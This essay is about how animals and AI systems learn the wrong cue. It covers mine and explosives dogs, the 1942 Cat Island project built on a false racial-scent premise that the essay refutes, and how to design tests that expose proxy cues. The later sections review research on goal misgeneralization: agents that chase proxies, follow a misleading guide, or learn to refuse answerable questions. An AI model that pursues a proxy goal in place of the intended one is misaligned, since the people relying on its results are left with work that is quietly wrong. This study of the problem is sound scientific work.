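Dogs learn about places as well as odours. *The role of context specificity in learning* (Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel, 2005) describes an experiment with seven highly trained explosives dogs on two paths. Path A had five hidden explosives and path B had none. The dogs soon searched less on path B. When the researchers later hid explosives there, the dogs were much less likely to find them.

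The dogs still knew what explosives smelled like, but they had learned, correctly, that searching path B was never rewarded. The path had become a cue for the absence of explosives, and it kept suppressing their search after it was no longer accurate.

Many working dogs spend their days searching places like path B. Waggoner (2021) describes dogs that repeatedly search sensitive sites where nobody may bring explosives, even for training. In *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues (2015) explain that dogs trained with frequent finds tend to stop responding where finds are rare. Planting known targets slows the decline but is often difficult or dangerous.

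Simulants are appealing to plant because they are harmless. But if dogs can tell simulants from explosives as well as Kranz and colleagues found, a dog might keep searching the building keenly but learn to look only for the simulant.

### Soldiers as bait on Cat Island

People who train dogs to detect explosives know that explosives give off something a dog can smell, but in 1942 the US Army spent months training dogs to recognize an odour that nobody had shown to exist.

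That June William Prestre, a Swiss dog trainer living in New Mexico, wrote to the War Department to propose training dogs to find and attack Japanese soldiers by smell. According to HistoryNet, he believed that Japanese people had a distinctive scent, though he had no scientific basis for this. He imagined packs working without handlers, and asked for Japanese Americans to serve as targets. General Lesley McNair, commander of the Army Ground Forces, at first refused because he feared that Japan would retaliate against American prisoners. The Army then chose about two dozen men from the 100th Infantry Battalion, a unit of Japanese Americans from Hawaii, and flew them south in November without telling them why. The dogs lived on Cat Island, off the coast of Mississippi. The men slept on another island at first, to keep their scent away from the kennels.

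Major James Lovell, who selected the men, recalled the plan forty years later in Densho's *James Lovell Interview* (1983). The trainers were to put the men's sweat and blood on the dogs' food and teach the dogs to "bite only Japanese". Lovell thought the idea was stupid. Yasuo Takata, one of the soldiers, described simpler methods in a reunion memoir in *‘D’ Days* (1972). Each man hid in the undergrowth with a jar of horse meat. When a dog found him, its trainer fired a shot, and the man fell as if dead, holding a piece of meat in front of his neck. The dog ate the meat and licked his face. Takata could not tell whether the dogs had been following the meat or the men.

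The dogs became so friendly that the soldiers had to drive them off with whips, slingshots and rocks. To make them fierce, Prestre had the men beat chained dogs with knotted burlap bags. The dogs then practised tearing at a bag held in front of a padded man's throat, on the command "Kill". Trainers taught the wolfhounds using dummies in Japanese uniform with meat tied to their necks.

### What the dogs learned

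Most of the attacks were poor. HistoryNet reports that few dogs in a pack could find a man without human help, and that those that could were clearly drawn by the horse meat. As the dogs got to know the soldiers, they often grabbed the meat and ran. Another soldier, Tokuji Ono, remembered dogs that heard the command to kill and only sniffed the men's feet. Lovell recalled that a man could fight a dog for an hour, then pat it on the head, and it would follow him away wagging its tail.

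Lieutenant Colonel Ridgely Gaither inspected the project in January 1943. Dogs ran up to a dummy or a padded soldier and snatched at meat tied to the throat. If the man fell over, the dog trotted back to its place and received more meat. Gaither saw no intent to harm and compared the display to a vaudeville act. The dogs were performing a routine that had earned them food without requiring them to hurt anybody.

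Tracking went better. Two soldiers, Ray Nosaka and Katsumi Maeda, began training the bloodhounds by dragging meat all over the island. By the end, Takata wrote, the hounds could trail both men anywhere without it. He joked that the dogs had mastered "the Japanese scent", but human scent differs between individuals, and dogs that always followed the same two men could succeed by learning each man's scent, without finding anything the two had in common.

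The same doubt applies to the project's most impressive result. The Army brought in an experienced trainer, Sergeant John Pierce, who prepared three dogs with the help of two Japanese American soldiers. Gaither reported that these dogs could tell "Japanese" from "American" soldiers and attacked only on command. But the dogs knew Pierce and had practised attacking the two soldiers, so they could have passed Gaither's test by recognizing individuals or by obeying Pierce. A better test would have used strangers of both ancestries, dressed alike and carrying no meat, with a handler who did not know who was hiding where.

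### A false premise and bad training

Prestre's project had two independent faults, its premise and its choice of stand-ins. Popular accounts usually emphasize the premise. The National Park Service's *Japanese Americans on Cat Island* states that dogs distinguish people by scent, which comes from diet rather than ancestry, and that the soldiers did not eat what Japanese troops ate. Age, sex, illness and hygiene also affect body odour, but the point about the stand-ins is sound. Even if Japanese troops had smelled different because of their food or surroundings, men from Hawaii eating US Army rations would have been the wrong sample.

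Better training could not have made up for this false premise. Even if a careful trainer had removed the meat, used hundreds of helpers and never rewarded a dog for finding anyone of other ancestry, the dogs should have performed no better than chance when they met strangers, because there was no common odour to learn. Under Prestre's methods, the dogs could succeed by relying on meat and familiar scents instead, which hid the problem.

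The training would have failed even if a racial scent had existed. The dogs met the same few men again and again, usually with horse meat, and both the individual men and the meat were easier cues to learn. The men fed the dogs in one exercise and beat them in another. Prestre also used whips and electric shocks, and Lieutenant Colonel A. R. Nichols, who ran the project, estimated that Prestre had ruined all but fifteen or twenty of the dogs.

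The Army dismissed Prestre on 2 February 1943 because of these results and methods, but it had not yet given up his theory. Gaither and Major John Kimmell, who reported on a second inspection, still thought that dogs could learn to detect Japanese soldiers and be useful in the jungle. Ten of the soldiers stayed to work with Pierce for about another month. Efforts to train dogs on a Japanese scent disappeared from the reports only after the Quartermaster Corps took over the island in April.

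The Quartermaster Corps set its scout dogs a task they could learn, which was to respond to any human scent except their master's. Its July 1943 manual told trainers to reward the dog themselves, instead of letting the "enemy" feed it, and to keep changing the person who played the enemy. HistoryNet describes one of the island's later trainees, a German shepherd called Champ, who learned to stop, stiffen and prick up his ears when he detected a stranger.

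## Tests that missed the wrong cue and tests that expose it

The three dogs that Sergeant Pierce prepared on Cat Island passed their inspection with the same two soldiers they had practised on. In the Kubinka trials, dogs that had presumably trained under Soviet tanks ran at Soviet tanks again. Neither test separated the cues that had appeared together in training, so neither could show which cue the dogs were using.

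Adding more sites of the same kind to a test does not help. If every mine is freshly buried and no other soil is loosened, a dog that follows loosened soil will score the same as a dog that follows mine odour, whether the test has ten sites or a thousand. To distinguish the two dogs, the test needs a site where one cue is present without the other.

### Breland and Bailey's precautions

Breland and Bailey tried to include such sites in their 1971 study for the US Army. They began with five dogs but dropped three basset hounds, one of them deaf, and finished with two Labradors, Son and Pearl.

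To prevent the dogs from learning positions, the trainers placed the mines at random from the first indoor lessons onward. This keeps a dog from always choosing the third bucket, but the dog can still remember a particular mine in an outdoor lane. The trainers built 55 outdoor lanes with at most nine mines in each, which makes fewer than 500 mines, yet the results list 1,046 trials for Son alone. Unless the trainers often moved the mines, he must have met some of them several times.

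Staff were told to avoid sounds and movements that might guide the dog. Pfungst's work with Clever Hans suggests that people cannot reliably follow such an instruction. In many sessions, one technician also placed the mines and another, who did not know their positions, rewarded the dog. The second technician waited for the first to signal or probe before telling the dog it was right. This was an improvement, but the first technician still knew where the mines were and may have been in the dog's view.

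To remove human scent as a cue, staff washed the mines, handled them with clean gloves and tongs, and raked the soil to spread any scent that remained. They also used decoys, which have a suspected proxy cue but not the target. Some were buried objects that might carry human scent, and others were empty holes. To keep the dogs from following one another, staff used fresh buckets and, where possible, worked each dog in a lane no other dog had used that day.

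They could not remove every trace of digging, so they tried to make the traces equally common at spots with and without mines. They raked and levelled the soil over mines, decoys and empty holes. The filled spots later sank slightly, but those with mines sank no more than those without.

Romba had planned to avoid the digging altogether. His design for a training minefield had several hundred ceramic sleeves set permanently in the ground. Each would hold a removable container of soil, and some containers would also hold a mine. Staff could then rearrange the mines every day without digging new holes. The person moving them would lie on a cart 14 inches above the ground to avoid leaving scent there.

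### Results at home

The table shows how often Breland and Bailey's two dogs responded correctly at their home site in Hot Springs between April and June 1971. In the remaining trials, the dog gave a false response or did not complete the trial.

| Depth of mine | Son, correct | Pearl, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 263 of 411 (64%) | 172 of 237 (73%) |
| 2 inches | 184 of 305 (60%) | 267 of 330 (81%) |
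| 3 inches | 114 of 247 (46%) | 49 of 69 (71%) |
| 4 inches | 14 of 83 (17%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The decoys could have shown whether the dogs were responding to the digging. But Breland and Bailey sorted the false responses by the depth of the mine, not by what the dog had sat at, so their results don't distinguish a sit at an empty hole from one on bare ground. The monthly letters they sent the Army may have had more detail.

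The effect of depth is indirect evidence that the dogs were smelling the mines. A deeper mine needs a bigger hole, so a dog that relied on signs of digging should have found the deep mines at least as easily as the shallow ones. Son clearly had more trouble finding the deep mines. Pearl had too few trials at four inches to add much evidence. Breland and Bailey left open whether the dogs used smell, touch, sight or some combination.

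The dogs also searched a lane where the mines had been in the ground for four months. Each dog found three, including one buried four inches deep. Most of the practice lanes were 40 feet long, but this one was 90. The dogs made all their finds in the first 40 feet and tended not to search farther. They had apparently learned to expect a 40-foot lane, which nobody could have noticed while the lanes stayed that length.

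### Results at Aberdeen

In late June the trainers took Son and Pearl to Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, where the Army's mines had been buried for two years. In nine days the dogs found no mine deeper than half an inch.

The trial doesn't establish that the dogs had relied on fresh digging at home and could not manage without it, because so much else changed too. The soil was harder, and a mat of dead grass covered many of the lanes. Heavy guns were firing nearby, and more people were watching than the dogs were used to.

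The Army's old mines at Aberdeen also seemed to smell different from the practice mines used in Hot Springs, which had contained only a light dusting of the explosive tetryl instead of a full charge. Early in the Aberdeen trial, the dogs responded to the practice mines when staff laid them on the grass, but ran past the Army's mines even after sniffing them. The dogs had probably trained on too narrow a range of mine smells, much as some bomb dogs trained on pure TNT could not recognise other TNT.

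On the second day, the trainers dug up some of the old mines, led the dogs to them and told the dogs to sit. After a few trials the dogs began to respond to uncovered mines, and once staff had cut and raked the grass, the dogs found some just below the surface. By then they were being trained as well as tested, so the later finds reflect both what they already knew and what they could learn in a few days.

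Two small experiments bear more directly on whether Pearl was responding to the digging. The trainers removed one mine and left the hole open, then dug a second hole farther along the lane where there had never been a mine. Pearl sat at the first hole as if the mine were still there and ignored the second. Both holes were freshly dug, which suggests that she was following an odour the mine had left in the soil. But the comparison was made only once, and the people present knew which hole had held the mine.

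On another occasion, staff drove the teeth of a rake into the ground all along two lanes, and the dogs found more mines there than in the other lanes that day. The marks ran the full length of both lanes, so the dogs could not have used them to locate the mines. The marks may have let more odour escape, or they may have encouraged the dogs to search harder.

We cannot calculate a detection rate for Aberdeen. The proving ground's staff, who had access to the mine positions, recorded the data, and Breland and Bailey's own notes cover correct and false responses but not missed mines. The trial also lacked a comparison to isolate the effect of the mines' age. The Army could have buried fresh mines of the same type at the same depth in the same lanes. If the dogs had found those but not the old ones, that would have suggested they relied on something that time had removed. If they had missed both,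 the soil or the distractions would have been the more likely cause. Even with the first result, we could not have told whether the dogs relied on traces of digging or on the odour of the mine, because both may fade with time.

In his 1974 report, Romba put the limit for smelling an M14 through compacted soil at half an inch, citing his September 1971 technical note on how well specialised mine dogs found mines in an aged minefield at Aberdeen. Son and Pearl's deepest find was also at half an inch. Romba was the Army's technical director for their project, and both dogs stayed at Aberdeen afterwards, so his note may describe the same dogs or even the same runs. The matching depths are therefore not independent confirmation.

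### When the cue does not matter

Breland and Bailey assumed that once mines had been buried for months, the visible signs of digging would be gone and the dog could find them only by smell. They added that "it does not matter what cues the dog might be utilizing", because the practical question was whether it could find the mines.

This position is reasonable if the test ground closely resembles the ground where the dog will work. A soldier about to cross a field needs to know how many mines the dog will miss there. If bent grass leads the dog to every mine, the soldier is as safe as with a dog that smelled the explosive.

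The argument fails when the relationship between cue and target changes. Suppose a test field contains 90 recently buried mines and 10 old ones with no surface traces. A dog that follows signs of digging finds the 90 and misses the 10, which meets the 90 percent standard that the Corps of Engineers set in 1944. In a field with only old mines, the same dog finds none. Its score was accurate for the test field, but nobody could have used it to predict the result in the second field without knowing which cue the dog followed.

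Trainers also need to know which cue an animal is following before they can correct a failure. If Breland and Bailey had recorded only a low score at Aberdeen, they would not have known whether to retrain the dogs on the Army's mines, cut the grass or move away from the guns.

### What each test reveals

Different tests expose different cues. The table shows how three imaginary dogs, each following one cue perfectly, would do when all the mines are shallow enough to smell. In a double-blind test, neither the handler nor anyone else the dog can observe knows where the targets are. A blank search covers ground that contains no target.

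| Test | Follows mine odour | Follows digging | Follows handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh mines, handler knows where | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fresh mines and refilled empty holes, handler knows which are which | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Blank search of undisturbed ground, handler suspects a mine | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Fresh mines, double-blind | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Old mines with no surface traces, handler knows where | Passes | Fails | Passes |
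| Old mines and refilled empty holes, double-blind | Passes | Fails | Fails |

#### Decoys

A decoy tests only the cues it shares with the target. Nolan and Gravitte used several kinds in their four field tests of 1975 and 1976. They filled in 405 holes across the two sites with nothing buried in them, and also planted human urine, fertiliser, spent shell casings, and oil or petrol. Their most informative decoys were practice mines with no explosive. These have much the same casing as live mines and are also buried in holes, so a dog that sits only at live mines must be using another cue, most likely the explosive.

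The dogs alerted at a much larger share of the live mines than of the practice mines and other decoys, which is good evidence that they were not simply following digging. Over the four tests they made 903 alerts at live mines and 1,144 false alerts. Only 265 of the false alerts were at something the researchers had planted. The other 879 were at places where the researchers knew of nothing, and those alerts still need an explanation.

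Nolan and Gravitte suspected debris and explosive residue from earlier military use. The dogs had found an unexploded mortar round and many old shell casings at the Wisconsin site. But residue is a convenient excuse on a firing range, as it is at a traffic stop, and it cannot be assumed to account for all 879.

#### Blank searches

A blank search measures how often a dog alerts on ground known to be clean. Nolan and Gravitte left several lanes empty without telling the search teams. A handler who knew a lane was empty could score perfectly on it by reporting nothing. Lit and colleagues also didn't tell handlers that the areas were empty, but their church study led the handlers to expect a find.

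Dogs may lose interest if they search for a long time without food. Romba's 1974 test trails had between zero and six hidden problems, and every trail ended with a target in plain view. A dog could correctly search a trail with no hidden problems and still earn its reward.

A blank search of undisturbed ground will not catch a dog that responds to signs of digging rather than to mines. Romba tested mine dogs on empty holes around 1970 and found that they rarely gave false alerts where there was neither an object nor a trace of burial. Dogs that had sat at the empty holes could therefore have passed such a search.

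#### Double-blind tests

Nolan and Gravitte called their tests double-blind because the scorekeeper's sheet of mine positions stayed sealed until the team reached the start. The scorekeeper then opened it and walked about nine metres behind the dog. He helped the handler stay inside the lane and said after each sit whether it was correct. The tests were therefore not strictly double-blind, because someone near the dog knew the answers. His position behind the dog limited what it could have seen, but the handler could hear him.

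A scorekeeper without a list could mark each sit and let somebody else check it later. The handler would not know which sits to reward, but Nolan and Gravitte's results suggest that this is manageable. They gave two of their three groups of dogs no rewards during the second half of each test, and let those dogs earn food elsewhere after the search. The groups did not differ significantly in how many mines they found, although with five dogs in each, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

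#### Changed sites

The same researchers tested dogs twice on one minefield at Yuma, in the Arizona desert. In October 1975, less than two weeks after the mines were buried, the dogs found 67.3 percent of the live mines. In June 1976, after wind and rain had altered the surface, they found 85.7 percent and gave fewer false alerts. If they had depended on signs of fresh digging, they should have found fewer mines in the second test.

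The dogs also had more experience by June, and Nolan and Gravitte thought that more odour might have soaked up through the soil. They suspected, too, that the crew had spread explosive odour onto the decoys while burying the mines, which would have made the October test unfairly hard. The results are still strong evidence that the dogs did not rely completely on fresh digging, but they do not measure how much the odour cue improved with time. Yuma's loose sand and larger mines may explain why the time since burial hurt detection so much less there than it seemed to at Aberdeen.

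A lower score at a new site does not by itself prove that the dogs learned the wrong cue. Evans describes a trial near Kabul in 2002 and 2003 in which the number of mines that dogs found varied with humidity over a single morning. The dogs found many mines when the sun first reached the ground and moisture was evaporating, fewer afterwards, and more again as the air dried. If a dog was tested at dawn at one site and two hours later at another, the time of day might be the only important reason for a lower score at the second site, even if the soil, the mines or the lack of fresh digging appeared to be the cause.

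### How many decoys are enough

Suppose a dog alerts at a proportion p of empty holes, and that each hole is an independent trial. The probability that it passes n holes without an alert is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A dog that alerts at 80 percent of empty holes passes a test of five empty holes with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. A dog that alerts at 10 percent passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so it is more likely to pass than fail.

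To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one alert, the examiner needs enough holes to lower the probability of passing to 0.05. That number is n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Share of empty holes where the dog alerts | Chance of passing five | Holes needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0003 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 5 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 29 |
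| 5% | 0.77 | 59 |

By the same formula, a dog that alerts at 45 percent of empty holes still has about a 5 percent chance of alerting at none of five. If a dog passes this test, the examiner can be fairly confident that it alerts at fewer than half of empty holes, but not that it ignores digging.

With 29 holes, an examiner who fails any dog that alerts even once may fail good dogs by chance. A dog that ignores digging but gives a false alert at 2 percent of all places, dug or not, has a 44 percent chance of alerting at least once in 29 holes. A fairer test would include an equal number of undisturbed spots, so the examiner could check whether the dog alerts more often at the holes.

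The trials may also not be independent. Twenty-nine holes that the same person dug on the same morning in the same soil are closer to one condition repeated than to 29 different ones. If the dog earns food at the mines but not at the holes, the test also gradually trains it to ignore the holes. In the earlier Rescorla-Wagner example, the dog stopped sitting at empty holes after only three rounds. Examiners can reduce this dependence by withholding all food until the test is over, or by spreading the holes over several days and sites.

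### Current standards

Some modern standards address the problem of fresh digging by calling for mines to age in the ground. The Lebanon Mine Action Center's *Guide for the use of Mine Detection Dogs (MDD)* (2023) requires examiners to test dogs on real examples of the explosives they will search for, at the depths they will work at. The targets should have been in the ground for at least three months, a national preference that the centre may allow an organisation to vary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03 OME Part 2 JSP 482 Ch 10* (2019) requires buried mines to weather "for some time" before a training area is suitable for use.

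The Lebanese rules also require staff to put a small piece of metal, no heavier than 15 grams, under each training target. A dog could learn to find the metal, so staff should also bury pieces without explosive elsewhere in the test area as decoys. If staff bury everything at the same time, the decoys test whether the dog is responding to freshly dug soil as well as to metal. The guidelines for preparing the test area do not specify how many decoys to bury. With only five, a dog that alerts at one decoy in ten would probably pass.

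Dogs that come to Lebanon already trained must spend at least a month getting used to local conditions, such as soil and weather, before their accreditation test. A poor score is then more likely to reflect a lasting problem. Breland and Bailey's dogs, by contrast, began their tests the day after they reached Aberdeen.

For real searches, at least two dogs must cover the ground in different patterns, so that the second cannot follow the first. The handler must then be confident enough to walk over the ground, though that confidence is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The use of two dogs dates to early humanitarian mine clearance in Afghanistan, and Evans notes that the board reviewing the international standards confirmed in 2018 that two separate searches were enough to consider an area clear.

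How much the second dog helps depends on why the first one misses mines. If each dog misses 20 percent and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. But if both learned to follow signs of digging, and those signs have disappeared from 20 percent of the mines, both dogs will miss the same mines, and together they will still miss 20 percent. Using a different search pattern does not help. The second dog would need different training, or both would need to have passed a test on old mines.

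## Goal misgeneralization in reinforcement learning experiments

Testing a dog on old mines means waiting months for the mines to age, but a researcher with a simulated agent can move the target between runs and repeat the test thousands of times. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in simulated agents. One of these, with a coin-collecting agent, is still the standard illustration, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the problem.

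### Two goals with the same best policies

Let π be the agent's policy, R the intended reward and R′ the proxy reward. Let D be the situations the agent meets in training and D′ those it meets in use. V_R(π, D) is the average total reward, measured by R, that π earns in D.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call training ambiguous between two rewards if the same policies are best under both:

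argmax_π V_R(π, D) = argmax_π V_R′(π, D)

Here "argmax" means the set of policies with the highest score. The two rewards diverge substantially if, in some other set of situations D′, every policy π′ that is best under R′ does very badly under R:

V_R(π′, D′) ≪ max_π V_R(π, D′)

An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it is among the best under reward R in training, but in the new environments D′ it is among the best under a different reward R′ and very poor under R. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method may return such an agent if training is ambiguous between two substantially divergent rewards and the method may return any agent that does best in training. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because training scores can't distinguish agents that misgeneralize from agents that don't.

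The result gives no probability, and it describes optimal agents. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, described earlier, is closer to practice because it covers nearly optimal agents and training that includes a few exceptions.

Langosco and colleagues also needed a way to tell a misdirected agent from a broken one. They compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In the first, the agent is pursuing some goal:

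p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

The sum runs over all candidate goals. η(R) is how plausible goal R was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is how likely an agent pursuing R would be to take path τ. The second explanation has the same form but sums over fixed rules of movement that serve no goal. If the first explanation fits better on average and the agent still earns little reward, Langosco and colleagues count the case as goal misgeneralization.

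The researchers tested this method on a small grid. One policy walked to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. Another policy had memorized a route and behaved randomly when it started elsewhere, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. In a large environment, the sums become too long to compute, and it is hard to say how plausible each goal is before observing the agent. The researchers therefore relied on watching what the agents did in their video game experiments.

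### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and tries to reach a coin worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few routes.

In training, the agent that ran past the moved coin had always found it at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and randomizing it in more levels reduced the failure further.

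An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Even the agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than that, so they may have responded to it slightly. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm, and their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

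Langosco and colleagues examined the agents' two parts, an actor and a critic, to find out whether the agents were moving right or heading for the wall. The actor chooses actions, and the critic guides the actor's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic gave high estimates near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times. In the same training, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

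### Corners, colours and keys

In a second game, the agent was a mouse in a maze with cheese in the upper right corner. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other mice with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. The corner became an imperfect guide to the cheese, but the mice still relied on location until the region was quite large. The CoinRun agent had needed only a little variety in training.

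In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape, so this choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

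A well-known failure in the game Montezuma's Revenge looks similar but has a different cause. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that had to climb a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Its learned reward model rewarded reaching the rung as well as getting the key, so the agent was collecting all the reward on offer. This is reward misspecification, unlike the case of the agent that hoarded keys, which got no reward for the extra ones.

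### An agent that followed the wrong guide

Langosco and colleagues designed their games to produce goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found a case of it in an agent that other researchers had trained to learn by imitation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost it for each wrong one. A partner that knew the order often travelled with the agent and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order.

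Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as closely and kept losing reward, scoring far below an agent that moved at random. Its reward had always depended only on the spheres, but its training also included a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner especially noticeable.

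The agent could observe the reward it had just received, so it could have worked out that its guide was wrong. But the expert guides in training were never wrong, so nothing in training taught the agent to check. This makes the case harder to classify under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent could have carried out the intended task. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if a little further training would make it good at the task. The agent could clearly find its way around, but the test does not show that it could abandon a bad guide and discover the order by trial.

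Two of their other examples involve no misleading partner. In one, an agent collected apples, as well as shields that protected it from monsters. It trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem. In the other example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknown numbers. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

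### Why some features win

Neural networks that only classify images make similar mistakes, which researchers call shortcut learning. Shah and colleagues collect several examples. Narla and colleagues noticed that their skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Zech and colleagues found that a network predicted pneumonia more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of mistake by showing a network wolves only in snow, and the network then called any husky in snow a wolf.

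A shortcut makes a classifier produce a wrong label, but it can lead an agent to take a long series of competent actions towards the wrong goal. This is why Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe goal misgeneralization as learning a shortcut reward instead of a shortcut policy.

Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier for the network to detect or comes up more often. For instance, an agent finds keys more often than it opens chests, so it has more chances to learn to value keys. Training then reinforces what the agent learned early. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts every connection in the network according to how much the change would improve the result, so features that already have a strong effect on the network gain influence fastest. Once the agent can get nearly all the available reward by using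 those features, training does little to teach it anything else, an effect known as gradient starvation.

Brown and Young measured these effects in agents that learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents. Each agent chose between two objects at a time, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of them in colours and shapes it had never seen. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. What agents learned to value in the first stage persisted through the second, and if the two objects shared a feature, it held back learning about the new object's other features.

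Their model gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. If we ignore the model's allowance for agents confusing one feature with another, and set the value of a fully learned goal to 1, training on an object changes the value of each of its features i by

Δvᵢ = (1 − V) kᵢ / Σk

V is the object's total value before training, kᵢ is how fast the agent learns about feature i, and Σk is the sum of these rates over the object's features. The table shows an agent that trains on red crosses and then on black crosses, using invented rates of 4 for crosses and 1 each for red and black.

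| After training on | Cross | Red | Black | Total for red cross | Total for black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red crosses | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Black reaches 0.04, rather than the 0.20 it would have reached if the agent had trained only on black crosses, because the cross shape already accounts for most of the reward. The agent also ends up preferring red crosses to black ones, although the second stage of training rewarded only black ones, so someone who knew only about that stage would predict the wrong choice.

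The full model has 57 fitted parameters, shared by all agents. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order usually mattered less than it does in the example.

The preference for shape may not carry over to other agents. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent mostly chose colour over shape, although both teams used the same training algorithm and gave their agents images of the mazes. Brown and Young trained only one copy of each agent and used one type of network. Nobody can yet reliably predict which feature a new agent will follow in a new task.

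### Did the agents have goals?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that the agents had goals. "Move right and avoid obstacles" describes the CoinRun agent about as well as "try to reach the end of the level", and it sounds more like a habit. The disagreement between the actor and the critic adds to this doubt, because it leaves unclear whether the agent's goal, if it had just one, was to reach the wall or to move right.

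Brown and Young's results are some evidence that the agents had goals. For each agent, they scored the objects based on some of its choices and used the scores to predict its other choices. The predictions were right for about 90 percent of pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though the agents had never had to choose between most of these objects in training. But an agent that simply moved towards whatever looked most like a cross would also be consistent, so the result is stronger evidence against erratic behaviour than for anything like a purpose.

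Some agents plan by generating a target and then working out how to reach it, so they have goals in a more literal sense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such agents. It calls the distinction between capability failures and goal failures a sensible abstraction of behaviour but does not build on it, because judging whether a target is good requires knowing whether the agent can reach it. A component that learned to reject bad targets reduced both kinds of failure in these agents.

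Another objection is that the agents did nothing wrong, because a person who watched only the CoinRun training levels could not have told whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the wall. That ambiguity supports the main claim of the 2022 papers, that correct rewards can leave the intended goal undetermined. The objection is stronger against treating the experiments as evidence that goal misgeneralization is common. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show it, and that such examples give little information about how often it occurs in practice.

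### Tests with language models

Recent work has moved to language models that act as agents, for example by searching the web or running code. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined models that learned through reinforcement learning when to use such tools. If certain wording tended to appear in training requests that needed a tool, the models began to use the tool whenever that wording appeared. In tests where the wording was present but the tool wasn't needed, unnecessary use rose by up to 39 percent. This happened only in models that had already learned to use the tool reliably. The finding fits Langosco and colleagues' view that goal misgeneralization requires robust skills, and suggests the problem can appear as an agent gets better at its task.

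*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also used keys. Its agents had to reach a goal on a grid, and some grids contained a key that opened nothing. One test placed a useless key on one of two equally short paths and compared the agents' choices with their choices on the same grid without the key. The paper conjectures that models may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that instructions in the prompt do not always override this. If so, the misleading association came from general training rather than the task, which makes it harder to find and remove.

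Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They trained a small language model on sample answers from two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. The model learned to speak as each about half the time. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

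| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions labelled A | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy on questions labelled B | 40% | 0% |

The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training had selected Alice, including her refusals. Training on label B instead selected Bob and ruined performance on A. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 and then 2026 improved performance on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero, so a developer who kept retraining on the latest tasks would always have had a model that failed on the next year's.

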